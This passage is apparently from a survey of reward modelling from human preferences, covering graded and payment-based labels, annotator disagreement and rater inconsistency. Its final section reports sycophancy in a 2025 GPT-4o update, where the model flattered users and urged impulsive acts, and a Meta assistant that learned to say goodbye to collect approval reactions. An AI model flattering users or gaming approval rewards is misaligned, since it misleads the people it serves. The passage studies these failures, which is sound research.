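On new pairs from the training dataset, the differences were below one point. In both cases the benefit is learning from less data. All four kinds of label have the same average, so with unlimited data they lead to the same rewards, including any reversals. For example, a typo that 99% of people notice still gets a label of 0.99, and a dangerous dose that 70% notice still gets 0.70.

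A second test, which varied the proportion of ties among 32,768 training pairs, produced clearer evidence about preference strength. Without ties, the Gemma model ranked about 94% of new pairs correctly, but its loss against the exact shares was 6.48. Giving every response the same reward would have produced a loss of only 0.69, so the gaps between the trained model's rewards must have been far too wide. With 25% ties, the loss fell to 0.60. Accuracy on RewardBench changed little and showed no consistent pattern, except that training on ties alone failed.

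Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, treat a grade as a range of reward gaps instead of a share of people. Their model has a threshold for each grade, and

P(grade k or higher) = σ(gap − threshold for k)

Suppose the thresholds for "slightly better", "better" and "much better" are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with matching negative thresholds for the other response. With a gap of 2, raters choose "much better" in 27% of cases, "better" in 35%, "slightly better" in 20% and a tie in 11%, and they prefer the other response in 8%.

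Training learns the thresholds together with the rewards, whereas earlier methods set such numbers by hand. Llama 2, for instance, tested subtracting a margin of 3 from the gap for the strongest grade and smaller margins for the others. But learned thresholds need their own penalty. If a model can fit every grade, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 lowers the loss further, so without a penalty both grow without limit. The penalty then helps determine the overall scale, as it does with unanimous binary labels.

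Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models with seven or eight billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested them on RewardBench and a similar benchmark. In 7 of the 12 resulting comparisons, the version with symmetric thresholds had a higher average score than the hand-set methods and the other threshold methods. All runs used the same random seed, so the narrower differences may be due to chance.

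One comparison used the plain Bradley-Terry model, with HelpSteer2 and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Grades reduced the number of errors on RewardBench from 433 to 282, and the average gap in favour of the wrong response from 3.83 to 0.50. The drop in the gap is hard to interpret because the gap, unlike the number of errors, depends on the overall scale of the rewards. The penalty on the thresholds keeps all rewards small, and a developer can compensate for a difference in scale by changing λ.

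The threshold model also predicted preference strength better than the hand-set methods. On 448 test pairs, it predicted the exact grade for 29.7% and came within one level for 72.5%. When the researchers fitted thresholds to the finished reward models from the hand-set methods, the best results were 16.1% exact and 48.7% within one level. Random guessing among the seven levels would give the exact grade 14% of the time.

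Two tests added noise to the grades. Moving grades by one level had little effect, even when it affected every label. Average scores on RewardBench stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for clean labels. Replacing a quarter of the labels with random grades did no visible harm, and the model still learned something useful with half replaced. Neither test resembles the noise that causes reversals, because a shift of one level can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't make the worse response win, and random grades favour neither response.

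### What an improvement is worth

A grading scale has a top level, so it can't separate a large improvement from an enormous one. Whitfill and Slocum avoided this limit by asking their five labelers to put an amount of money on each improvement. The 25,000 pairs of responses came from Anthropic's data and from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. One labeler answered 6.34 for replacing the spreadsheet error "#NAME?" with a proper list of data structures, but only 0.13 for a more formal definition of "nuclear family". The researchers divided each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation so that labelers who named large sums wouldn't dominate.

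Their method trains the reward gap to match the payment w:

loss = (gap − w)²

This loss is lowest when the gap equals the average payment. In the Casper example, the fitted gap between A and B would be −3, which has the correct sign and size.

The examples of the typo and the dangerous dose show how much information each kind of label preserves. Suppose raters who notice the dangerous dose either pay 100 to correct it or grade the correct answer "much better". Everyone else either pays 1 for the answer they choose or grades it "slightly better". The grades use the thresholds from the earlier example.

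| Label | Gap for the typo fix | Gap for the dose correction | Dose gap divided by typo gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 4.60 | 0.85 | 0.2 |
| Grade | 0.98 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Payment | 0.98 | 69.7 | 71 |
| True utility | 1 | 100 | 100 |

Grades are enough to make the dose matter more than the typo, but only payments come close to the true ratio of their importance. The remaining error comes from raters who miss the mistake, and changing how their answers are recorded can't correct it.

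The labelers didn't actually pay anything. If they overstated every amount by the same factor, dividing by the standard deviation would cancel the exaggeration. But people may exaggerate more for some improvements than for others. For example, they might name a high price for a safety fix to appear responsible, since they don't have to pay it.

Whitfill and Slocum checked whether payments contain usable information by comparing payments on held-out pairs with the rewards learned by DPO and by their own method. Their method's squared error was 56% smaller than DPO's. The comparison favours their method because it was designed to minimise that error, while DPO's rewards have no connection to money.

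A more informative experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. Labelers compared the two models' responses to each prompt, stated payments, and then said which model they preferred overall. Training could change only the mix of the two models. If each model gives one fixed answer per prompt, DPO favours the model that wins at least two of the three comparisons, and the payment method favours the one with the larger total payment.

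The payment method chose the labeler's preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83.3%. The methods disagreed in 48 cases. Labelers were indifferent in 12 of these, which counted as correct for both methods. In the other 36, the payment method was right 32 times and DPO 4 times. This is direct human evidence that correct labels for each prompt can lead to the wrong choice of model. However, each case covered only three prompts, and the same people stated the payments and chose the model, so some may have just added up their own numbers.

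The second experiment simulated a full training run. An existing reward model scored pairs of responses from UltraFeedback. DPO used only which response scored higher, while the payment method used the exact difference in scores. The seven-billion-parameter model trained with the payment method earned an average reward 50% higher than the one trained with DPO, on a scale where the starting model scores zero. After 2,000 steps, the payment method had already passed the final result that DPO took more than 14,000 steps to reach. The two methods did about equally well on pairs with close scores, but the payment method did better on pairs with large differences.

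Every binary label in this simulation was correct, so label errors can't explain the result. But the methods differ in both their loss functions and their labels. DPO can keep widening the gap for a pair with a single label, whereas squared error gives each gap a finite target. A control that used squared error with the same target for every pair would separate the effect of the loss function from that of the labels. The simulation also gave the payment method exact differences, which no human can provide.

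The third experiment repeated the training with the real payments. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how important each pair of responses was and whether the two differed in substance or only in style.

| Measure | DPO | Payment method |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response on held-out pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
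| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, since the payment method improved on important pairs and got worse on style, but the evidence is weak. Both methods did worse than chance on pairs that differ in substance. The two style figures match 6 out of 9 and 5 out of 9, so they may rest on very few pairs. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the payment method won 55% more often than DPO but still lost about 94% of its contests.

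### Strength from agreement and response times

Developers may be able to learn how strong preferences are without asking raters for anything extra. Kaufmann and colleagues' method, ResponseRank, groups comparisons, for example by annotator, and ranks those in each group by a sign of preference strength, such as a fast response. Ranking within groups prevents the method from treating a slow reader's choices as weak preferences.

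Suppose an annotator makes one quick choice and one slow choice, and let s₁ and s₂ be the reward gaps in favour of the chosen responses. ResponseRank maximises

exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1) × exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1)

The first factor rewards the model for making the quick choice's gap the largest, and the second for making the slow choice's gap positive. With gaps of 2 for the quick choice and 1 for the slow one, the product is 0.49. Swapping the gaps lowers it to 0.22. The Bradley-Terry model assigns the two choices a combined probability of 0.64 either way, so it favors neither order. If a group contains only one comparison, ResponseRank is identical to Bradley-Terry.

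The researchers also introduced a measure of learned preference strength, the Pearson distance correlation, which is the correlation between the true and predicted sizes of utility differences, regardless of which response has the higher utility. A model that gets every size right but ranks every pair in the wrong order would score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

In simulations with known utilities, ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry's results with 61–83% of the data. The researchers repeated each simulation 100 times, using three ways of generating choices and response times, and gave each group of comparisons its own response speed. The advantage was largest when choices and times contained no noise. Shuffling the response times made ResponseRank clearly worse, which confirms that it used them. A method that assumed an exact formula linking time to strength, but ignored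 the differences in speed between groups, did worse than Bradley-Terry.

These simulations were designed so that stronger preferences produced faster choices. Kaufmann and colleagues tested response times on real annotations. They trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 crowdworkers and four annotations for each pair, and evaluated them on the benchmark RewardBench 2. Response times performed poorly, although they predict choices well in psychological experiments. The researchers suspect that the recorded times reflect other work, because annotators also had to rate several qualities and justify their answers. Using the annotators' own statements of whether a preference was slight or clear improved accuracy by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

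Agreement between the four annotators worked best, raising accuracy by 3.0 points over Bradley-Terry. It also matched Bradley-Terry's final result with about 30% fewer pairs, though measuring agreement requires several annotations per pair. But agreement is a choice rate. Four annotators will usually agree about a typo and often split over a dangerous dose, so ResponseRank would rank the typo as the stronger preference. The accuracy gain shows that agreement helps a reward model predict which response is better, but it doesn't show that agreement measures how much better that response is.

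The researchers also trained agents in three simulated-robot tasks and one driving task, using the true difference in reward to indicate how strong each preference was. The agents generally improved, but the differences in performance were often within the margin of error.

### Reversals or better accuracy?

The experiments differ in what they can reveal about a wrong order.

| Experiment | Stand-in for true utility | What it tests |
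|---|---|---|
| Aouad and colleagues, simulated personas | Average of the personas' utilities | Reversals between responses |
| Whitfill and Slocum, three prompts | The labeler's overall choice | Wrong choice between models |
| Siththaranjan and colleagues, jailbreaks | Labels of safe and unsafe | Preference for unsafe responses |
| Whitfill and Slocum, simulated run | Scores from a reward model | Cost of ignoring strength |
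| Kaufmann and colleagues, simulations | Known utilities | Strength and accuracy |
| Liu and colleagues; Afsharrad and colleagues | Benchmark labels | Mainly accuracy |

None of these studies tests the case in which skewed perceptions lead human raters to favour the response with the lower average utility. A direct test would show many people the same pairs of responses and ask which response they prefer in each pair and how much they would pay to get it instead of the other. It would then count how often the majority choice and the average payment favour different responses. Using real payments would make the test more convincing, and it would also need an independent check of each response to catch errors that most raters miss.

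## What annotation data and surveys show

Whether binary judgments distort a reward depends on how much raters disagree, whether they would give the same answer twice, and whether their errors favour one side. Researchers have looked for these conditions in annotation datasets and opinion surveys. Such data never include people's true utilities, so it is easier to find the conditions for distortion in them than to show that a reward actually reverses people's preferences.

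### How often annotators agree

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) reports that the early agreement rates mentioned at the start ranged from 63% on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data to 73–77% on summaries. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

The same agreement rate can come from very different splits on individual pairs. If each rater chooses A with probability p, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 63% could mean that raters split about 75 to 25 on every pair, which gives a reward gap of about 1.1 for each. It could also mean that they are unanimous on 26% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, which gives fitted gaps that are infinite for the unanimous pairs and zero for the others.

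Broukhim and colleagues provide more recent figures. They took 100 prompts with two responses each from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. Some of their 94 participants read the responses and others heard a synthetic voice speak them. Each response received about nine ratings on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers then calculated the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between responses, as opposed to differences between raters and chance. If this share is r for one rater, the reliability of an average over k raters is

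k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

| Raters per response | Reliability for text | Reliability for audio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

By the usual conventions, values below 0.5 are poor and 0.75 is good. A single rater's judgment is therefore unreliable, and most preference datasets have only one label per pair.

These figures cover all the responses together, so they don't directly show how well one person can choose between two answers to the same prompt. A further analysis tests this more directly, using GPT-4o's ratings of the responses. On the prompts where GPT-4o's two ratings were furthest apart, one person's preferred answer matched the whole panel's 76–78% of the time. Where its ratings were closest, the two preferences matched 49–52% of the time, which is about chance.

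Readers and listeners preferred the same response on only 53 of the 100 prompts, although both groups got the same words. Some of this disagreement must be chance, since many pairs were close and agreement rose when the researchers left those out. A second panel of readers would have shown how much. But the medium seems to have changed some preferences, because a statistical model fitted the ratings significantly better when it let the effect of the medium vary from prompt to prompt.

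### Raters who contradict themselves

People with different tastes can disagree without anyone making a mistake, but it is harder to explain why one person would rate the same response 10 once and 100 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such contradictions in PRISM and in the harm ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), where 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (maximally harmful).

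They flagged a contradiction whenever one person's ratings for two similar prompts differed by at least 15 points. This happened in 55% of 43,933 pairs from PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs from PluriHarms. The PRISM figure is hard to interpret, because the researchers matched the prompts and not the responses, and a person can reasonably give different ratings to different answers. Only 44 of the flagged cases involved the same prompt and the same response from the same model. The researchers sorted these by their likely cause:

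| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | A reply to "Hello" rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model rated 87 and 54 |
| Misread task | 4 | A response that merely repeated the prompt rated 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | Agreement with a political statement rated 63 and 85 |

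The categories are the researchers' interpretation. Someone might also rate a greeting differently because they had just seen a much better or worse response.

In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared prompts that made the same request in different words. In 17% of 281 cases, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help in pushing a nuclear reactor past its safety controls, and 0 to another version of the request. The analysis used only three pairs of prompts, which a single researcher judged to be equivalent. In one pair, the first prompt asks how a security researcher would find weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", and the second asks for detailed steps without that limit. A rater could sensibly consider the second more harmful.

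People may also fail to notice when someone changes their answer. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), participants compared unfamiliar texts, and the experimenter secretly swapped some of their stated preferences. Participants missed 91% of the swaps. This suggests that asking raters to confirm their earlier labels would catch few errors. It doesn't mean that 91% of the original choices were arbitrary, because participants may have had weak preferences and forgotten them.

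### Do the errors favour one side?

Contradictions alone don't reverse a ranking, but errors that favour a particular kind of response can.

Broukhim and colleagues found two such tendencies. Raters gave higher scores to whichever response came second. The researchers had varied the order, so this effect can't reflect quality or favour either response overall. Raters also gave higher scores to longer responses, perhaps because they were better. But the effect was about 40% larger for people who read the responses than for people who heard the same words. If that difference is real (it was only just statistically significant), at least part of the effect must come from how people take in the response. Unlike the order effect, a preference for length can affect the learned reward.

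Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency has a direction too. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated this ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in a random set of the rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Most raters had an average ratio below 1. The more consistent half of raters scored prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistent raters are systematically more permissive, and that pooling everyone's ratings makes the result too permissive.

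However, the ratio is a doubtful measure of inconsistency in this dataset. Li and colleagues had a language model write versions of each request at 11 levels of harm, from benign to clearly dangerous, and selected prompts from across that range. A theme can therefore contain both an innocent question about self-harm and a dangerous one. A rater who scores both questions 80 gets a ratio of zero and counts as perfectly consistent, while one who scores them 10 and 90 gets a high ratio. The permissive raters may therefore have been more discerning. Repeating some prompts would be a better test, because a careful rater should give the same prompt a similar score each time.

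The study's main figures also need correcting. According to the abstract, filtering out inconsistent raters moves average ratings by more than 13 points and changes the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. But the 13.2 points are the difference between the average ratings of the two halves of the raters. Removing one half would move the overall average by about half of that, or 6.6 points.

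To classify the prompts, the researchers simulated panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Panels of consistent raters classified 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) differently from panels drawn from all raters, and panels of inconsistent raters classified 11 differently. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. Even the 11% is probably higher than it would be in ordinary data, because 64% of the PluriHarms prompts come from the three middle levels of harm, where a few votes can change the majority.

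The choice of raters can thus change safety labels on borderline prompts, but the study doesn't establish which raters are right or whether filtering would produce a better reward model. A developer also couldn't easily screen raters in advance, because their demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency. Li and colleagues did find that people with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm ratings and more educated people gave lower ones. But all the traits together explained only 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% counting combinations of traits, compared with 27% for features of the prompts. A minority with unusual needs may therefore be hard to find from demographic data.

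### Cycles in chatbot votes

Xing applied the cycle test to 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena to check whether any single set of rewards can reproduce them. Xing left out ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and pairs of chatbots with fewer than 100 remaining votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 chatbots.

Thirty-one reward gaps are enough to place 32 chatbots on one scale. They determine the gaps for the other 43 pairs, so the votes could depart from the scale in 43 independent ways. Xing split the variation in the log odds into a part that some set of rewards can match and a cyclic part that no rewards can match. The cyclic part was 4.2% of the total.

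Random variation in votes creates some cycles even if Bradley-Terry is true. To measure this, Xing fitted a Bradley-Terry model, used it to generate 2,000 artificial datasets with the same number of votes per pair, and repeated the calculation on each. The cyclic part averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in one dataset in twenty. If Bradley-Terry were true, a value as high as the one in the real data would occur about 0.8% of the time.

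The misfit is real but small, at 0.0013 bits per comparison after correcting for random variation. For a pair with a choice rate near 50%, this corresponds to an error of about two percentage points in the predicted rate. Errors of that size could reverse the ranking of two nearly equal chatbots, but not of two that are far apart.

The result also depends on how ties count. When Xing treated each tie as half a win for each side, the probability of such a result by chance rose to 6%. The cyclic part was largest for coding prompts, where answers take effort to check, but the coding result alone wasn't statistically significant. There was no excess for mathematics, although one might expect mathematical answers to be hard to check as well.

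Uneven attention is one possible cause. Another is that the votes pool people with different tastes and many kinds of prompt. Each chatbot's record also averages over thousands of answers, while a reward model has to score individual answers. It isn't possible to tell from these votes whether cycles are more common among individual answers.

### An opinion survey with two winners

Shirali and colleagues used opinion polls to check whether Borda count and average utility pick different winners in real data. In one poll, the Pew Research Center asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to seriously consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers divided the respondents into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and people who leaned towards neither party (7%).

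Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although it was each group's second or third choice. Average utility favoured "not at all likely", the first choice of Republicans and the second choice of people with no party leaning. The Borda winner also changed when the researchers shifted a fifth of the weight among the answers each one is compared with. The invented example of the medium-length summary shows the same pattern.

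However, the researchers inferred the comparisons and utilities from a model, since nobody in the survey compared two answers or stated a utility. The model assumes that an answer's popularity within a group is proportional to the exponential of its utility. If 40% of a group chose one answer and 10% chose another, the utility gap is ln 4, about 1.39. The model gives everyone in a party the same utilities, so it treats disagreement among Democrats as noise. Small changes in an unpopular answer's share also have a large effect on its utility, which drops as much when the share falls from 2% to 1% as when it falls from 40% to 20%.

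Respondents were also describing their own plans, so it is unclear what it would mean to choose one answer for everyone. This question was also one of a few exceptions in the 19 Pew surveys the researchers examined. The two rankings agreed on most questions, possibly because the groups usually gave similar answers. The example therefore shows that the two methods can disagree on realistic patterns of opinion, but not that they often do.

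### What binary labels leave out

Two policies can each have 60% approval even if one divides people far more sharply. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an abortion policy that people love or hate and a traffic policy they mildly like or dislike. A scale with more points would reveal the difference.

In a study of how much finer scales help, 39 people in Thailand answered 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale. Two methods used the answers of up to 20 people to predict how the other 19 would respond. One averaged the answers and pulled the result towards a typical distribution. The other used a neural network, which could learn, for example, that a mildly negative answer from someone who is usually harsh means little.

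With binary answers, the network needed about 17 people to match the accuracy of averaging 18 people's answers. With five-point answers, it needed about ten. On the 11-point scale, it needed 54% fewer people than averaging did. On accuracy measures closer to those used in reward modelling, the reductions shrank to 29% for the five-point scale and 36% for the 11-point scale.

Finer answers thus contain information that a suitable method can use, though simple averaging loses much of it. The experiment doesn't show how people would have answered a binary question, because the researchers made the binary labels by collapsing the 11-point answers and assigning neutral ones at random. It also measured success at predicting other people's answers, which may be poor measures of utility.

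Reward models trained on binary labels seem to perform worse where opinions differ. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested a widely used open reward model on 150 pairs of responses. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response, and the researchers compared the average estimate with the model's prediction.

| Type of prompt | Correlation with the estimates | Average error |
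|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 0.80 | 16 percentage points |
| Several acceptable answers | 0.57 | 26 percentage points |

Correlations tend to be lower when the true shares are all close to 50%, but that doesn't explain the larger average error. The researchers then retrained the model with larger margins for pairs on which ten simulated votes from a language model agreed. The correlation for prompts with several acceptable answers rose to 0.63, and the average error fell to 23 points. Performance on prompts with one correct answer hardly changed. This was a small test of an older model, and the annotators were guessing what other people would prefer.

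Broukhim and colleagues collected ratings and binary choices from the same people, which shows how widely the rating differences behind a single label can vary. When readers preferred one response, their ratings of the two differed by 42 points on average, with a median of 34. Listeners expressed preferences at smaller differences, with an average of 28 points and a median of 20. A developer who converted ratings into labels and counted any difference below 30 points as a tie would discard more than half of the listeners' preferences.

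The listeners may have had weaker preferences, or they may just have used a narrower part of the scale. With the most expressive synthetic voice, the gap between listeners and readers was about 61% smaller. This suggests that a flat voice makes responses seem more alike, but the result wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Why ratings can also reverse preferences

Ratings would preserve more information about preference strength than choices do, but Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) criticise both methods in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*. They note that a system can win most comparisons and still be worse if it sometimes fails catastrophically, as in the earlier medical example. They also prove that average ratings on a scale such as 1 to 5 can reverse a preference, even if one perfectly consistent person gives all the ratings.

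The cause is rounding. Suppose a rater's utilities run from 0 to 5 and the rater rounds each one up to the next whole number. System X always writes stories worth 3.0, which get a 3. Half of system Y's stories are worth 2.1 and also get a 3, while the other half are worth 3.1 and get a 4.

| | Average utility | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| System X | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| System Y | 2.6 | 3.5 |

Rounding adds nothing to X's average and 0.9 to Y's, which reverses their order because 0.9 is more than X's true lead of 0.4. Rounding up adds less than one point to any rating, so it cannot reverse the order of two systems whose average utilities differ by a full point or more. A finer scale lowers that threshold. In the Casper example, by contrast, a binary comparison can reverse a difference of any size. The proof also assumes that the rater sees the steps of the scale as equal. If the step from 1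 to 2 feels larger than the step from 4 to 5, averages can also mislead.

Finer scales don't solve the problem of raters who use the same scale differently. Suppose three people have equally strong preferences, but two of them avoid extreme numbers:

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 100 | 50 | 50 | 67 |
| Response B | 40 | 60 | 60 | 53 |

B has the higher average utility because two people each prefer it as strongly as one person prefers A. But the average rating favours A, while a simple vote correctly favours B.

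Dividing each rater's scores by their standard deviation, as Whitfill and Slocum did with payments, would put B ahead. But if raters 2 and 3 used a narrow range because they hardly cared, the original average was right.

According to a result from economics that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky draw on, ratings from different people can be averaged if everyone agrees on the best and worst possible outcomes and gives them the same two numbers. This may be feasible in translation, where a developer can show raters a correct and an incorrect version, but a good story can take too many forms for this to work. PluriHarms similarly gave raters a question about the weather as an example of 0 and a request for help with child trafficking as an example of 100, but one rater still gave two similar prompts about reactors scores of 100 and 0.

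For open-ended tasks, they instead propose showing people samples from two systems and asking how likely they are to prefer each system. They tested this on stories written by people and by four versions of GPT-3. They expected raters to prefer larger versions to smaller ones and human writing to the smallest version's, but to be unable to tell human writing from the largest version's. The new method matched all five expectations and average ratings on a five-point scale matched two, though the expectations are assumptions about quality. The method compares whole systems, so it can help a developer choose between two finished models but doesn't supply the scores for individual responses that a reward model needs.

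## Systems trained on user approval

Chatbot users judge responses to their own questions, whereas paid annotators usually judge responses to other people's. Users' questions often concern their own beliefs and behaviour, so their approval can depend on whether a response agrees with them. Researchers call excessive agreement and flattery sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days of releasing it because of sycophancy.

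### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had judged this behaviour unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

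OpenAI first blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. Its second account, published on 2 May, described several changes made together, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the existing training rewards. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback probably amplified the shift, since it sometimes favours agreeable responses. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

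Adding a second reward can change which response scores highest overall, even if the main reward stays the same. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering reply 1 point below an honest one, while the thumbs reward scores it 2 points above. If the two weights add up to 1, the flattering reply gets the higher total once the thumbs reward has more than a third of the weight. OpenAI did not publish the weights it used.

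OpenAI combined several changes, so this case doesn't show the effect of binary labels alone. Training eight versions, one for each combination of the three named changes, would show how much the thumbs reward contributed, but not whether its effect came from the user feedback itself or from recording it as one of two values. Separating the two would require another version trained on graded ratings from the same users.

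Offline tests before the launch generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive user reactions and later called this the wrong decision. Its A/B tests look at thumbs ratings, direct comparisons and usage. If users approve of flattery, such a test has the same bias as the training signal, so it can't reveal the problem.

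OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised sycophancy tests, more weight on hands-on testing, early trials with volunteers and more detailed announcements. Most of these measures affect how the company checks a finished model. OpenAI's first account also included changes to training, such as giving much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would change what the feedback measures.

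### Training on real reactions

Meta has published a more controlled experiment. Han and colleagues trained three versions of Meta's assistant that differed only in how heavily training weighted predicted Love reactions, then tested each version on about a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on the Love reward | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
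| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a separate reward model trained on annotators' comparisons. Safety scores also fell, and the assistant became more cheerful. Reactions rose 28%, from about 1,000 per million messages to 1,280, which is a small gain in absolute terms. They increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

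The goodbyes came from the training data, in which users often gave a heart as they ended a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were therefore twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The version with the highest weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason and answered unclear messages with repeated goodbyes. Both versions trained on Love reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

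This experiment isolates the effect of adding an approval reward, but not the effect of its binary format. It also doesn't show that the extra reactions reflected lasting benefits. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave them more often on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. A 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of returning. Satisfied users may be more likely both to give hearts and to return, so training a model to collect hearts might not bring more users back.

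A second Meta project, *CharacterFlywheel*, trained social chatbots to increase engagement. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch did so. The exception was version 12, for which engagement per active user fell by 2.9% in the A/B test. The reward model had scored its responses above the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, well above the usual 50–65%, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testing. The developers then aimed to keep predicted win rates near 60%. They used models of thumbs-up reactions only to help select responses for fine-tuning, not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

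Some side effects have causes other than the reward. When the developers removed all emojis from responses before scoring them, the average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the increase to the chatbot copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

### How optimisation amplifies a bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. Take a prompt that contains such a belief, and divide the starting model's responses into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Let m_agree be the average of exp(reward/λ) over the agreeing responses, and m_correct the same average over the correcting ones. With the exact solution to the training problem,

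new odds of agreement = old odds × m_agree / m_correct

Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when m_agree is larger than m_correct. If the penalty λ is strong, this depends on whether agreeing responses have the higher average reward. If it is weak, a few responses with very high rewards can decide the result.

The table shows two examples in which the starting model agrees 20% of the time and every correction has a reward of 0. In the first, every agreeing response has a reward of 0.41, the gap that Bradley-Terry fits when 60% of raters prefer agreement. In the second, 90% of agreeing responses have a reward of −0.5, and the other 10%, perhaps especially charming ones, have a reward of 2. Agreeing responses in the second example therefore average −0.25, which is lower than the reward for corrections.

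| Penalty λ | Agreement after training, steady small bias | Agreement after training, rare high scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 19.6% |
| 1 | 27% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 59% |
| 0.1 | 94% | almost 100% |

In the second example, a developer who trained cautiously would see sycophancy fall slightly and might conclude that the reward was safe. But stronger training with the same reward would make the model agree most of the time.

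If the Bradley-Terry model fits the labels, the difference in average reward between agreement and correction depends on the average log odds that raters choose agreement. Agreement can therefore win most pairs and still get a lower average reward. Suppose it wins 60% of the votes in nine-tenths of the pairs but only 1% in the rest, where the correction is excellent. The average log odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so corrections get the higher average reward.

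Shapira and colleagues measured how often rewards favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a correct one. They generated 128 responses to each question, instructing the model to endorse the user's error in half and correct it in the other half. Public reward models gave the correcting responses a higher average score on most prompts, but favoured the agreeing responses on roughly 30–40%. This doesn't show that raters preferred agreement on those prompts, because a reward model may fail to identify the right answer.

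The researchers then drew several responses to each prompt from an ordinary model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they drew more responses per prompt, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward favoured it and fell on the others. This confirms that the direction of the bias predicts the direction of the change. That result is almost inevitable when the same reward is used to select responses, but the test is still useful because the researchers had measured the bias on a different model's responses.

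Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of every response that endorses a false belief. When m_agree is larger than m_correct, the smallest sufficient penalty is

λ × ln(m_agree / m_correct)

In the first example this is 0.41 at every λ, and in the second it is 0.88 when λ is 0.5. Each penalty returns agreement to exactly 20%. Shapira and colleagues proved that, among all models that agree no more often than the starting model, the corrected model is closest to the result of ordinary training. They didn't train a model with the correction, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. To apply it, a developer needs a way to detect both false beliefs and agreement, and training could exploit the detector's mistakes. The correction also doesn't remove any sycophancy already in the starting model.

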